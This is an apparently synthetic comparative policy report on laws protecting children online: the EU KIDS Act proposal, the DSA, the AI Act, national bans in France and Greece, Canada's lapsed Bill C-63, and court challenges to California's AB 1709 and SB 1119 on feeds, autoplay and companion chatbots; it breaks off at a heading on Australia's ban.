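The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. These include systems that use deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. In both cases, the ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

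Proving all of this under the AI Act would be hard in an ordinary case. For example, if a chatbot told a lonely 13-year-old that it missed her and that nobody else understood her, a European regulator would have to show that the system exploited her age, changed her behaviour and was likely to do her serious harm. A Californian prosecutor could begin with the chatbot's words, because SB 1119 requires reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from claiming to have emotions or a special relationship with the user. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, notes that legislators did not design the AI Act with relationships between people and chatbots in mind.

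The AI Act also requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Unlike SB 1119, it sets no daily time limit for a child's chatbot and requires no parental controls or suicide protocol. The DSA guidelines help a little, because the European Commission used them to warn that chatbots and companions inside online platforms may worsen existing risks to minors. That warning is more useful against a chatbot inside a social media app than against a standalone one.

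### How the age-verification app works

California's device signal passes on an age that somebody typed. The EU's age-verification app instead relies on evidence:

1. The user installs the app and proves her age once, for example with a national electronic identity or a passport.
2. The body that checks this evidence sends the app a credential stating that she is over a certain age.
3. When a website asks for proof, the app shows it the credential and withholds her name and date of birth.

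The European Commission presented a prototype age verification app together with its 2025 guidelines. The app can show that someone is over 18 without revealing their exact age or identity, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for a safer online space for children*. It uses the same technical specifications as the digital identity wallets that EU countries are due to introduce by the end of 2026, according to *European Commission presented guidelines and age verification app prototype*, from Bulgaria's Communications Regulation Commission. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the app itself in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026).

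A child would need an adult's document or phone to pass as an adult, which is harder than typing a false age but still possible. The prototype's proof that someone is over 18 also cannot distinguish a 15-year-old from a 14-year-old, so a minimum age of 15 needs a credential proving that someone is at least 15.

Critics of the EU's plans have concentrated on privacy. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* quotes Agustín Reyna of the European Consumer Organisation, who said that age verification is "not a silver bullet" and raises serious data protection concerns. CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, warned that a large store of ages, identity credentials and links between children and parents would attract criminals. The app addresses some of these concerns, because websites never receive the identity document. It does not remove the need to store links between children and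 parents, because the Commission wants a parent or guardian to set up younger teenagers' accounts, and somebody has to record who that adult is.

### The proposed minimum age of 15

The European Parliament called for an EU-wide age limit before the Commission took up the idea. Its non-binding resolution of November 2025 proposed a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent agreed (European Parliament, 2025). According to the recitals, one in four children and young people uses a smartphone in a way that resembles addiction. In July 2026 an expert panel set up with von der Leyen's backing recommended restrictions for children under 13, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Europe's plan to protect kids online goes beyond an age ban* (2026). The Commission chose an age between 13 and 16.

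Its proposal of 17 September 2026 creates three tiers. The table sets them beside California's rules on social media.

| User's age | EU KIDS Act, as proposed | California from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | No social media account; a parent may give limited access to a children's video service | State law allows an account without addictive features, though most large platforms refuse users under 13 |
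| 13 and 14 | Only a restricted account that a parent sets up, for one hour a day at most | Own account, without a personalised feed or autoplay |
| 15 | Own account, without a feed based on tracking | Own account, without a personalised feed or autoplay |
| 16 and 17 | Own account, without a feed based on tracking | Own account; a personalised feed if a parent consents |

The one-hour daily limit applies to each service separately. According to Dreyer, parents may shorten it but not extend it, and they must be able to approve new contacts and limit their number. This is stricter than anything in AB 1709, which has no time limit. It also differs from the chatbot limits in SB 1119, which a parent can remove. A headline in The Next Web (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*) describes the cap as applying to teenagers, but the cap ends on a child's 15th birthday.

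For under-13s, the exception covers only video services designed for younger children. A child must be at least three and use the parent's account, again for no more than an hour a day. The service must turn off recommendations and search, and publish a risk assessment first.

The age limit applies to services with at least one risky characteristic, such as livestreaming to an open audience, contact with strangers, recommendations based on profiling, or a design that encourages heavy use. Dreyer points out that every large platform has at least one of these, and that small and new services get no exemption. The proposal leaves out messaging services, although much of the risk from strangers arises there. The age limit does not stop a child from watching videos without an account, and AB 1709 may have the same gap. The proposal's design rules would still apply to such visitors.

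Platforms would have six months to work out which existing account holders are under 15, and would then have to deactivate every account whose holder's age they could not establish. They could skip the check if they were already highly certain that the holder was at least 15, for instance because the account was old enough or had a credit card attached. An adult with a newer account who did not want to prove her age would lose the account, whereas under AB 1709 she would lose only the personalised feed and autoplay.

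#### Design rules up to 18

A larger part of the proposal concerns design. Article 9 forbids social media and video platforms from operating in ways intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors. Galissaire lists its examples: autoplay and endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull a child back, rewards for posting or livestreaming, and penalties for not returning. The prohibition covers more than the two features in AB 1709, and the examples make it more specific than the DSA's general duty.

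According to Stanciuc's summary, users under 18 would also get no feeds based on tracking, no notifications at night and no messages from strangers. Their profiles would start out private, with location, camera and microphone off. California lets a parent agree to a personalised feed for a 17-year-old, but the summary mentions no such exception in the European rule. The European protections would apply to every user until the provider established that the user was over 18, so adults would have to prove their age to get the ordinary service.

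The proposal also puts more of the burden on companies than AB 1709 does. Von der Leyen said platforms would have to show they are safe by design. LaCasse reports that the largest platforms would submit compliance plans and have an independent auditor review new products. The Commission could then order changes. It would have to finish an investigation within 90 days and could impose fines of up to 6% of global revenue. AB 1709 requires no audit, and a prosecutor must prove that a violation was at least negligent.

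None of this is law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on a text, and both can change the age. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* shows that it was still collecting public comments in October. If Parliament holds to its resolution, it will ask for 16. That would not be stricter in every respect, because the resolution would let a 13-year-old in with a parent's agreement and does not mention an hour a day for a "mini account".

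### Chatbots that act as friends

Article 14 of the proposal covers both AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said that chatbots could no longer play the part of human friends to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her description resembles New York's law, but the proposed text is less absolute, since it leaves room for a chatbot that comforts a child without being likely to create dependency.

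SB 1119 lists 14 kinds of output, which a company can test one at a time. The European test concerns how a relationship develops. Roeingh gives the example of a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely, says it missed her, and invites her back whenever she feels misunderstood. No single message looks harmful, but over months she may come to depend on the chatbot. A list of forbidden outputs can miss this pattern, although SB 1119 addresses several parts of it, including claims of emotion and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for support.

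The weakness of the European approach is that nobody knows exactly where attachment becomes dependency. Roeingh notes that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that a chatbot can feel like a friend just because its maker trained it to be agreeable. Article 14 does not expressly cover training. Providers would have to assess the risks before release, and all except micro and small businesses would have to keep monitoring them afterwards. Ongoing monitoring suits a harm that builds up slowly. SB 1119 ties its risk assessment to new releases and substantial changes.

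Memory shows the three approaches most clearly:

| Law | May the chatbot use a minor's earlier conversations? |
|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, as proposed | Not by default, except where safety requires it |
| California SB 1119 | Off by default under 16; allowed at 16 and 17 with safeguards; always allowed where safety requires it |
| New York's 2026 law | Not for personal matters from an earlier session, with no exception for safety |

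The European safety exception avoids the main flaw in New York's rule, but it lets a company keep very sensitive information, and the company would be the first to judge what safety requires.

According to Roeingh, one rule in the proposal covers AI companions and chatbots built into social networks, video platforms or games. Those services may not activate the chatbot automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. A separate chatbot app would still work for a teenager who downloads it, subject to the rules on dependency and memory. Press summaries have made the rule sound broader, as when Stanciuc writes that the proposal switches off AI companions for minors by default.

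### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a second law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would protect consumers of all ages. It would replace an older directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty specific duties for digital services, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council had not taken a position on it by then.

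Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that two of the act's rules would affect children. It would ban loot boxes, which are in-game purchases whose contents players discover only after paying, for minors, and it would let users turn off addictive features. AB 1709 has no rule on loot boxes. The off switch is less strict than AB 1709 because the features stay on until somebody turns them off, but unlike AB 1709, it would help adults. For minors, the stricter rules of the EU KIDS Act would matter more.

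The proposal would also ban dark patterns such as false claims that a product has almost sold out, and require clearer prices for purchases in virtual currencies. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 6% of global turnover for cross-border abuses. California's new design code bans dark patterns that lead children to give up data or privacy, so the European ban would cover more tactics that pressure people to buy.

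### France, Greece and other national limits

France came closest to a national ban. On 21 July 2026, its parliament gave final approval to a law barring children under 15 from social media, which *La loi qui interdit les réseaux sociaux aux moins de 15 ans* (Boero, 2026) called a first in Europe. The law was due to start in September, but on 14 August the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect, struck down its central article. A ban on phones in schools survived, according to *France's social media ban for under-15s is struck down* (Stanciuc, 2026).

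The Council's reasons were that the ban disproportionately restricted young people's freedom of expression and communication, and that the law had too few privacy safeguards, according to Journal de l'Economie's *Réseaux sociaux pour les moins de 15 ans* (2026). The government began preparing a new text. EFF made much the same complaints about AB 1709. However, California lets children keep an account, while the French law excluded them from the services altogether.

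Greek Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis announced in April 2026 that Greece would bar children under 15 from social media from 1 January 2027, the day AB 1709 takes effect. Greece already had a state app, Kids Wallet, that can confirm a child's age and provides parental controls. Denmark's government agreed with several parties in November 2025 on a limit of 15, with parents able to allow access from 13, and Spain's prime minister announced a limit of 16 in February 2026. These are political decisions, and announcing them does not legally bind platforms.

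Europe's longest-standing age limits are in privacy law. When a service relies on consent to process a child's data, the GDPR requires a parent's consent if the child is under 16, but each country can lower that age to as little as 13. Germany kept 16, France chose 15 and Belgium chose 13. These limits work like the parental consent laws of Georgia and Tennessee, but with a weaker check on who is consenting. The proposed EU KIDS Act would leave these limits in place. Dreyer notes that a German 15-year-old could open her own account under the proposal, but her parents would still have to agree to the use of her data.

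#### Why a national ban is hard to enforce

An EU member state has less freedom than an American state to add its own duties for platforms, because the DSA already harmonises them. Under a separate EU rule, an online company generally answers to the country where it is established, which for many of the largest platforms is Ireland. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that other member states may not impose general duties on such companies. A 2023 French law requiring parental consent for children under 15 ran into this problem and never took effect. RTL's *Un revers politique pour Emmanuel Macron* (2026) also describes EU law as part of the background to the August ruling.

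Countries have tried to overcome the obstacle by combining national law with the DSA. National law sets the age at which a child may use social media, and the DSA requires platforms to respect it. The 2025 guidelines support this approach by treating age verification as appropriate where national law sets a minimum age for a service. The Commission would then enforce the limit against the largest platforms, so a country that wants a strict ban depends on a regulator that its own parliament does not control.

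The EU KIDS Act would replace this arrangement with one age. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* aims to harmonise diverging national rules and give all children in the EU a similar level of protection. Dreyer adds that such a regulation leaves countries few ways to depart from it. In American terms, it would preempt both stricter and looser national laws. Spain probably could not keep a limit of 16, whereas the House's KIDS Act would let California keep rules stricter than the federal ones.

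### Canada's lapsed bill and its privacy law

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-63, which contained a proposed Online Harms Act, in February 2024. The bill lapsed when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025. It would have required large social media services to reduce the risk of users seeing seven kinds of harmful content, including content used to bully a child or induce a child to self-harm. It did not set a minimum age for social media or ban personalised feeds.

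The bill would have required services to publish safety plans, give users ways to report harm, and include design features that protect children. It left those features to later regulations, but its examples included parental controls and age-appropriate default settings. Once a service identified child sexual abuse material or intimate images shared without consent, it would have had 24 hours to remove them. A new Digital Safety Commission would have enforced the rules, with penalties of up to 6% of global revenue or C$10 million, whichever was greater.

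Canada's Bill C-63 resembles the DSA far more than AB 1709, but it concentrated on harmful content, while Article 28 of the DSA and all of AB 1709 apply whether or not a particular post is harmful. The Canadian bill would have had little bearing on an endless stream of harmless videos at two in the morning. Much of the opposition to it concerned other parts, which would have raised the penalties for hate crimes and allowed human rights complaints over hate speech.

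Canada's federal privacy law applies to platforms, and regulators have used it to protect children. In September 2025 the federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that TikTok had done too little to keep children off its service and had collected sensitive information about them. TikTok agreed to improve its age checks and to stop advertisers from targeting users under 18, except by broad categories such as language. The federal commissioner had no power to fine the company. Families and public bodies can also sue under ordinary injury law. Four Ontario school boards sued Meta, Snap and TikTok in March 2024 for more than C$4 billion, alleging that their products disrupt pupils' learning.

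A mass shooting moved the Canadian debate towards chatbots. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over conversations about violence, and that its staff had discussed telling the police but had not. Evan Solomon, the federal minister for AI, summoned the company to Ottawa to explain.

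That case raises the question of whether a company must warn the police about a user who may harm others. SB 1119 does not require this, and California's crisis rules concern a child who may harm herself. Connecticut and Rhode Island go a little further, because their chatbot protocols cover threats to other people. C-63 would not have helped either, because it covered services on which users share content with one another, not ordinary chatbots.

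### The seven tests applied

The table covers social media only. The Canadian column describes Bill C-63 as introduced in 2024 and takes no account of any later bill.

| Test | California AB 1709 | EU law in force (DSA) | EU KIDS Act, as proposed | Canada's Bill C-63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age covered | Under 16 | Under 18 | Under 15 for own accounts; under 18 for design rules | Under 18 |
| Ban or default | Ban on two features | General duty; guidelines recommend protective defaults | Ban on own accounts and on addictive design | General duties on harmful content and design |
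| Can a parent waive it? | No | Article 28 has no parental exception | A parent can open a restricted account at 13 and 14, but cannot extend the hour a day | No general waiver |
| Age check | Device's declared age, then a fallback | Depends on the risk | Required; the method varies with the rule | No general requirement |
| Maximum penalty | $50,000 per child | 6% of worldwide turnover | 6% of global revenue | 6% of global revenue or C$10 million |
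| Companies | Any with addictive features as a significant part of the service | Platforms open to minors, except micro and small ones | Risky social media and video services of any size | Large social media services, and smaller ones the government designates |
| In force? | From 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | No; lapsed in January 2025 |

As written, the EU KIDS Act is the strictest of the four on most of these tests. It places more requirements on platforms with 14-year-old users than AB 1709 does, protects older teenagers whom AB 1709 leaves out, and makes it harder for platforms to rely on an age the user types in. But California's rules bind platforms within weeks, while the KIDS Act's may change considerably before they bind anyone. Of the laws already passed, AB 1709 has stricter rules than the DSA for a 15-year-old's feed, but the DSA covers more ages and more kinds of risk.

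#### Percentages and sums per child

The maximum European fine for Meta would be about $12 billion, or 6% of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion. Penalties in California could reach that figure if Meta knowingly broke AB 1709 for about 241,000 children, a small part of the state's under-16s. For a video app with revenue of $10 million, the European maximum would be $600,000. The same app could owe up to $25 million in California if it negligently gave addictive feeds to 1,000 children. Such a penalty is unlikely because a Californian judge must consider the platform's size, but the risk gives a small company a stronger reason to exclude children than the European rule would.

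#### Regulators and lawsuits

The EU's main enforcer is the European Commission, which can demand documents, negotiate changes and impose fines itself, subject to court review. California's Attorney General and local prosecutors have to persuade a court to impose a penalty. The Commission can enforce a broad duty because it can also write guidelines, apply them and revise them as products change. A Californian company facing a penalty of $50,000 per child has a stronger claim to know in advance exactly what the law forbids, and AB 1709's definitions, though they leave some questions open, are more specific than Article 28.

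European regulators would have to coordinate their work under the EU KIDS Act. The DSA's authorities would supervise social media and app stores, the AI Act's authorities would supervise chatbots, and data protection authorities would keep their own role. Galissaire warns that one product or feature could fall under several laws. For example, three authorities might oversee the same conversation between a child and a companion chatbot built into a social media app.

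Private claims matter less in Europe than in California. The DSA lets users seek compensation for loss caused by a breach, but they have to prove the loss, and no European rule described here offers a fixed sum like the $5,000 per violation in California's AB 2. European families would therefore depend much more than Californian ones on what regulators chose to investigate.

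## Will the California laws survive in court?

On 4 November 2026, eight weeks before AB 1709 takes effect, Meta, Google and TikTok each sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to stop him from enforcing it. By 5 December no court appeared to have held a hearing or ruled. The state starts with an advantage because in August a federal judge refused to block the very similar feed rules in SB 976. He thought the three companies' personalised feeds were probably not speech. But he did not have to consider autoplay, the platforms' federal protection under Section 230, or a rule that parents cannot waive.

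### The three suits

Meta, TikTok and Google all rely on Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech, according to Law360's *Meta, TikTok, Google Say Calif. Teen Feed Ban Is Censorship*. Meta's complaint has five counts, listed in Rijo's *Meta sues California to block under-16 feed and autoplay ban* (2026). In two of them, Meta claims that the bans on personalised feeds and autoplay violate the First Amendment. In the other three, it claims that Section 230 overrides the two bans and the duty to delete some children's accounts.

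Google's suit, which also covers YouTube, is slightly narrower. Google challenges the feed ban on both grounds but the autoplay ban only under Section 230, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026). Google stresses parents' right to choose, while TikTok argues that it would have to redesign its service for younger users. TikTok filed in the federal Central District of California, while the other two suits are in the Northern District.

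Each company has brought what lawyers call an as-applied challenge, asking a court to declare the provisions it challenges unlawful and to bar Bonta from enforcing them against its own services. If Meta won, the order would protect Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but every other covered platform would still have to comply. A company that sues before a law takes effect must show a real threat of enforcement. To show this, Meta cites Newsom's signing statement and a legislative forecast of what prosecutions would cost the state, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Sues California Attorney General Bonta Over AB 1709 Ban* (2026).

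Bonta does not seem to have answered the complaints yet. His reply will probably resemble the one he gave when the same companies sued over SB 976 in November 2025. He argued then that algorithmic feeds are not expressive and that, even if they were, the law would only have to survive intermediate scrutiny, according to MLex's *California says social media law should be allowed to proceed* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025) reported that his office also accused the companies of targeting children with addictive features "solely to increase their profits".

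The ban starts on 1 January unless a court blocks it first. A preliminary injunction would stop enforcement while the case continues. To get one, a company must show that it will probably win, that it would otherwise suffer harm no later ruling could repair, and that an injunction would be fair and in the public interest. Meta asked for a preliminary injunction in its complaint but did not file a separate motion for one at the same time.

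A court could rule before January. According to the encyclopedia entry *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the trade group NetChoice sued over SB 976 on 12 November 2024 and had a hearing on 17 December. The judge ruled before the end of that month. The three companies' own suits over SB 976 took almost nine months to reach the same stage.

### Newspapers, parades and feeds

The Supreme Court has long protected people who select and arrange other people's words. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), it struck down a Florida law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Hurley* (1995), it held that Massachusetts could not force parade organisers to include a group whose message they did not want to convey.

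*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) applied this principle to social media. Texas and Florida had restricted platforms' power to remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but it explained that a platform expresses itself when it enforces its own standards about which posts to exclude. The Court said it was not deciding whether the same is true of a feed whose algorithm responds only to what users do online, with no regard to content standards.

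The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled on SB 976 in September 2025. It said feeds can range from those that express a platform's own message to those that reflect users' preferences. Because every company's algorithm is different, the court refused to let NetChoice argue on its members' behalf that their feeds are expressive. Each company would have to bring its own evidence, and Meta, Google and TikTok did so two months later.

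### The August 2026 ruling

Judge Edward Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on 5 August, divides the making of a feed into two stages. In the first, a platform removes or demotes posts that break its rules, such as those on hate speech. People wrote those rules, which express moral judgements. SB 976 does not regulate this stage.

In the second stage, software predicts how a user will react to the remaining posts. Meta's system estimates the probability that the user will like a post, comment on it or watch a video to the end. It combines these estimates into a single score, which determines the ranking.

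Davila found that the companies had not shown this second stage to be expression. They said their feeds conveyed a message like "we think you will find this interesting". He replied that nobody at the company decides what "this" is. A feed is full of cat videos because the user has watched similar videos before, not because the company's managers admire cats. It also did not matter that engineers had chosen the goal, such as keeping users engaged, because that choice conveys no message of its own.

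The companies also argued that SB 976 violates their users' First Amendment right to receive information. Davila answered that the law removes nothing from any platform and that minors can still search. The companies objected that search is a poor substitute on a site as large as YouTube, which has 20 billion videos. They have a point, since a teenager cannot search for something she has never heard of, but making speech harder to find is still a much milder restriction than banning it.

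An appeals court might disagree with Davila about the feeds themselves. He drew part of his reasoning from Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion in *Moody*, which only two other Justices joined. The majority treated Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds as expressive, although both were already personalised. Davila answered that one expressive ingredient does not turn the whole feed into speech. That reasoning works well for a feed that ranks posts purely by predicted clicks, but less well if the platform's formula also rewards accuracy or quality, because each post's score then combines a judgement about the post with a prediction about the user. Davila wrote that further evidence could show the feed rules to be unconstitutional.

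EPIC, which had filed a brief supporting the state, responded to the new suits in *Big Tech Companies Repeat Same Losing Arguments in New Challenge*. The title is fair on the First Amendment and the feed ban, since AB 1709 defines an addictive feed in nearly the same words as SB 976. It is less fair to the rest of the case, because Davila has not ruled on Section 230 or autoplay. His order also does not bind other trial judges, including those in the Central District, where TikTok sued, although a Ninth Circuit decision would.

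The autoplay ban is probably easier for the state to defend than the feed ban. Meta could argue that an unbroken stream is a way of presenting material, as on a television channel. But a platform may still show the same video, and the viewer only has to press play. Google also did not bring a First Amendment claim against the autoplay ban.

### What the state would have to prove

If a court decides that a feed is speech, California can still win, but it has to justify the restriction. The level of scrutiny the court applies determines how hard that is.

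| Level | When it applies | What the state must show | California example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law does not restrict speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim | SB 976's feed rules, if Davila is right |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law restricts speech regardless of its content | An important aim, and a burden on speech not substantially greater than necessary | SB 976's private-mode setting, which survived |
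| Strict scrutiny | The law singles out speech for its content | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it | SB 976's rule on like counts and the first design code's risk assessments, which failed |

The first design code required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material and to plan how to reduce the risk. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit objected that this made private companies censor speech for the state. Its March 2026 decision on the same code was about vague wording. Together with the rulings on SB 976, these decisions suggest that California does better in court when it regulates how a service works than when it regulates what users see or what companies must say.

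If courts follow that pattern, AB 1709 would face intermediate scrutiny at most, because its feed ban applies equally to football, politics and make-up. The companies argued in their 2025 suits that SB 976 restricts speech based on its content, which would call for strict scrutiny. Davila did not have to decide the point.

Under either test, AB 1709's main weakness is that it has no exception for parents, which is also what makes it strict. Meta argues that the bans cover every child under 16, however little time the child spends online. It offers its own measures as a better alternative: a two-hour daily limit that only a parent can lift, and switches for the personalised feed and autoplay. Rijo points out that many of these measures appear in Meta's August settlement with California.

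The settlement helps Meta because it shows that California accepted milder measures for the same users and apps. California can reply that a settlement is a compromise and that no other company has to follow it, though the second point is weak in a suit that concerns only Meta. Meta's alternatives could decide the case under strict scrutiny, but intermediate scrutiny does not require a state to choose the mildest measure that would work.

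Strict scrutiny would also raise the standard of evidence. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. The state's studies showed a correlation between such games and aggression, but the Court wanted proof that the games caused it. The Court also doubted that a state may make children's access to speech depend on a parent's permission, so a consent exception would not necessarily save AB 1709. In October, the Eleventh Circuit was more favorable to Florida's ban on accounts, but its rulings do not bind courts in California.

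### Must adults prove their age?

Adults have to pass AB 1709's age check before a platform may give them a personalised feed. The Supreme Court has been wary of such burdens. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it struck down a federal law against indecent material online, partly because the law would have kept adults from lawful speech. But in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), it applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check ages. The Court reasoned that minors have no right to see such material and that a state may require proof of age to keep them from it.

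*Paxton* only partly helps California, because most of what appears in a social media feed is lawful for a 14-year-old to see. But California also burdens adults less than Texas does. An adult who declines the age check keeps her account and loses only the personalised feed and autoplay, and for many people the device's age signal will establish their age without their noticing.

No court has decided whether California's age checks are constitutional. NetChoice told the Ninth Circuit that the checks in SB 976 violate the First Amendment and that the court could rule on them immediately. According to EPIC's *NetChoice v. Bonta (CA Addictive Feeds Law)*, the courts considered the challenge premature because the Attorney General had not finished the rules. That objection will be much weaker in January 2027, when the duty to check ages begins.

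Meta's new suit may not settle the question either, because it doesn't challenge the section of AB 1709 that requires an age check. But if Meta won on everything else, the check wouldn't apply to its services, because the act requires one only for addictive features.

### Does Section 230 override the ban?

Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of something another person posted, and it overrides conflicting state laws. The companies could therefore win under Section 230 even if their feeds are not speech.

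Google argues that picking the next YouTube video is publishing, according to *Google sues to block California's under-16 feed ban on YouTube* (Rijo, 2026). Meta relies on *Doe 1 v. Twitter*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision. According to Bot Mutiny, Meta cites it for the principle that a state may not attack the way an algorithm sorts and distributes users' posts. But the decision also let the plaintiffs go ahead with a claim about Twitter's faulty system for reporting images of child abuse.

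California can cite other Ninth Circuit cases. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, the court allowed a claim over the design of Snapchat's speed filter. In *HomeAway v. Santa Monica* (2019), it let a city regulate bookings on rental sites because the sites could comply without monitoring what their users had posted. A platform can likewise comply with AB 1709 without examining any posts, which is probably the state's best argument. The companies will argue that arranging posts is publishing whether or not anybody examines them, and *Doe 1* gives them some support.

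Both sides risk contradicting themselves. The companies call the feed their own speech when they invoke the First Amendment, but other people's information when they invoke Section 230. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit, an appeals court in Philadelphia, held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech and that Section 230 therefore did not protect them. California told Davila that the feeds merely pass on what users post, but that makes a feed look very much like the material Section 230 covers.

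The companies have less difficulty relying on Section 230 in California than in Pennsylvania, because the Ninth Circuit has usually treated selecting and arranging users' posts as part of publishing. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether Section 230 protects recommendations but decided the case without answering that question.

On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal in the states' suit over harm to teenagers and refused to delay the trial (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order*, 2026). This more recent order is little evidence of whether the California laws will survive, because a court can dismiss a pretrial appeal without deciding what Section 230 protects, and Meta settled about two weeks later.

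### Would the chatbot law fare better?

The November suits do not challenge SB 1119. If a later suit does, Section 230 will probably be less useful than it is against AB 1709, because it covers information that comes from someone else and a chatbot writes its own sentences. A company could argue that the user's prompt supplied the material, but that is hard to defend when a chatbot tells a child that it has missed her.

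The First Amendment is a greater threat to SB 1119 because the bill's list of 14 kinds of output targets particular statements, such as a claim to be conscious. If a chatbot's words are protected speech, these rules appear to depend on content and would probably have to pass strict scrutiny.

Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words are protected speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was brought by the mother of a boy who died by suicide after using Character.AI. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case. California could also use Davila's reasoning to argue that nobody at the company chose the words. That argument is weaker for chatbots than it was for feeds, because chatbot makers train their models to follow written principles about tone and values, which resemble the content standards that the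 Supreme Court protected in *Moody*.

The list's rules on obscene material and suicide would survive more easily than its rule against disproportionate praise. States can already keep obscene material from minors, and preventing suicide is about as compelling an aim as a state can have. The harm from disproportionate praise is harder to prove, and a company could argue, as NetChoice did about the first design code, that the wording is too vague for it to know what to avoid.

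The other duties in SB 1119 raise separate issues:

- The notice that a chatbot is an AI system should be fairly safe, because courts apply a milder test to disclosures of plain facts about a product.
- The risk assessments resemble those the Ninth Circuit rejected in the first design code. But they concern how a company's own product behaves, not what strangers post, and a court might accept that difference.
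- The time limits say nothing about content, and a parent can lift them.
- The rule that notifications start switched off is less secure. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024) blocked SB 976's default limits on notifications at night and during school hours.

Companies have less reason to sue quickly because most of SB 1119 doesn't take effect until July 2027. OpenAI would find it awkward to challenge a law it asked Newsom to sign, so a lawsuit is more likely to come from a trade group or a smaller company.

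### AB 2 and the new design code

AB 2, like Utah's app-store law, is hard to challenge in advance because families, not officials, will bring the claims. A platform will have to wait until a family sues to raise its constitutional and Section 230 defences, and the first appeal could be years away.

Those defences will work against some claims and not others. A family that blames a dangerous filter can rely on *Lemmon*. A family that blames the platform for recommending a particular video has a harder case, because that claim comes close to treating the platform as the publisher. AB 2 would survive either way, since it only sets the damages for claims that succeed.

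The new design code, AB 2246, is easier to challenge because the Attorney General and local prosecutors enforce it. Legislators removed or rewrote the parts of the first code that the Ninth Circuit had blocked, but NetChoice had also argued that the code violated the First Amendment and the constitutional limits on state regulation of interstate commerce, and that COPPA and Section 230 overrode all or part of it. NetChoice could make most of these arguments against the new code.

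### If one part falls

A court that finds one provision unlawful has to decide whether the others can remain in force, a question lawyers call severability. Federal courts apply California's test to California's laws. Under that test, the remaining provisions must make sense as a text, work on their own, and be something the legislature would have passed without the unlawful part.

The courts have removed individual rules from SB 976 and left its ban on feeds without consent in place. The outcome for the first design code was less clear, because the Ninth Circuit blocked its risk assessments in 2024 but said it was too early to tell whether the rest could survive.

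AB 1709 divides fairly cleanly, as this reading of the act shows.

| If a court blocks | What remains |
|---|---|
| The feed ban | The autoplay ban, with an age check for autoplay |
| The autoplay ban | The feed ban, with an age check for personalised feeds |
| Account deletion | Both bans; platforms could keep under-16s' accounts but would have to switch the features off |
| Both bans | The Attorney General's power to name other features, and the advisory commission |

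The last row is the most doubtful, because a court might not believe the legislature would have passed so little. If the power survived, the Attorney General could still try to add infinite scroll or notifications.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's protections for minors and replaces them with new ones. If a court blocked the new protections but left the deletion in force, children would have less protection than before. The state would have a good argument that the legislature never meant to remove the old rules without replacing them, so the deletion should be blocked too. The same argument applies to AB 2246, which repeals the first design code.

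If a court strikes down the ban in AB 1709, the rules for personalised feeds will depend on the court's reason. If it objects that the ban overrides parents, SB 976 will apply instead, and children under 16 will need a parent's consent for these feeds, as 16- and 17-year-olds will anyway. If it finds that feeds are protected speech, or that Section 230 covers them, SB 976's feed rules will probably fail for the same reason. Meta would still have to offer teenagers a feed without personalisation, as it agreed in the settlement.

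## What is known about whether such rules protect young people?

Nobody can yet measure how AB 1709 or SB 1119 affects children, because the main rules of both laws have not taken effect. The closest large test is in Australia, which since 10 December 2025 has required major social media platforms to prevent under-16s from having accounts. After three months, fewer children had accounts, but most still used the platforms, and their wellbeing had not measurably changed. Research on the features that California restricts has mostly been done on adults.

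### Australia's ban after three months

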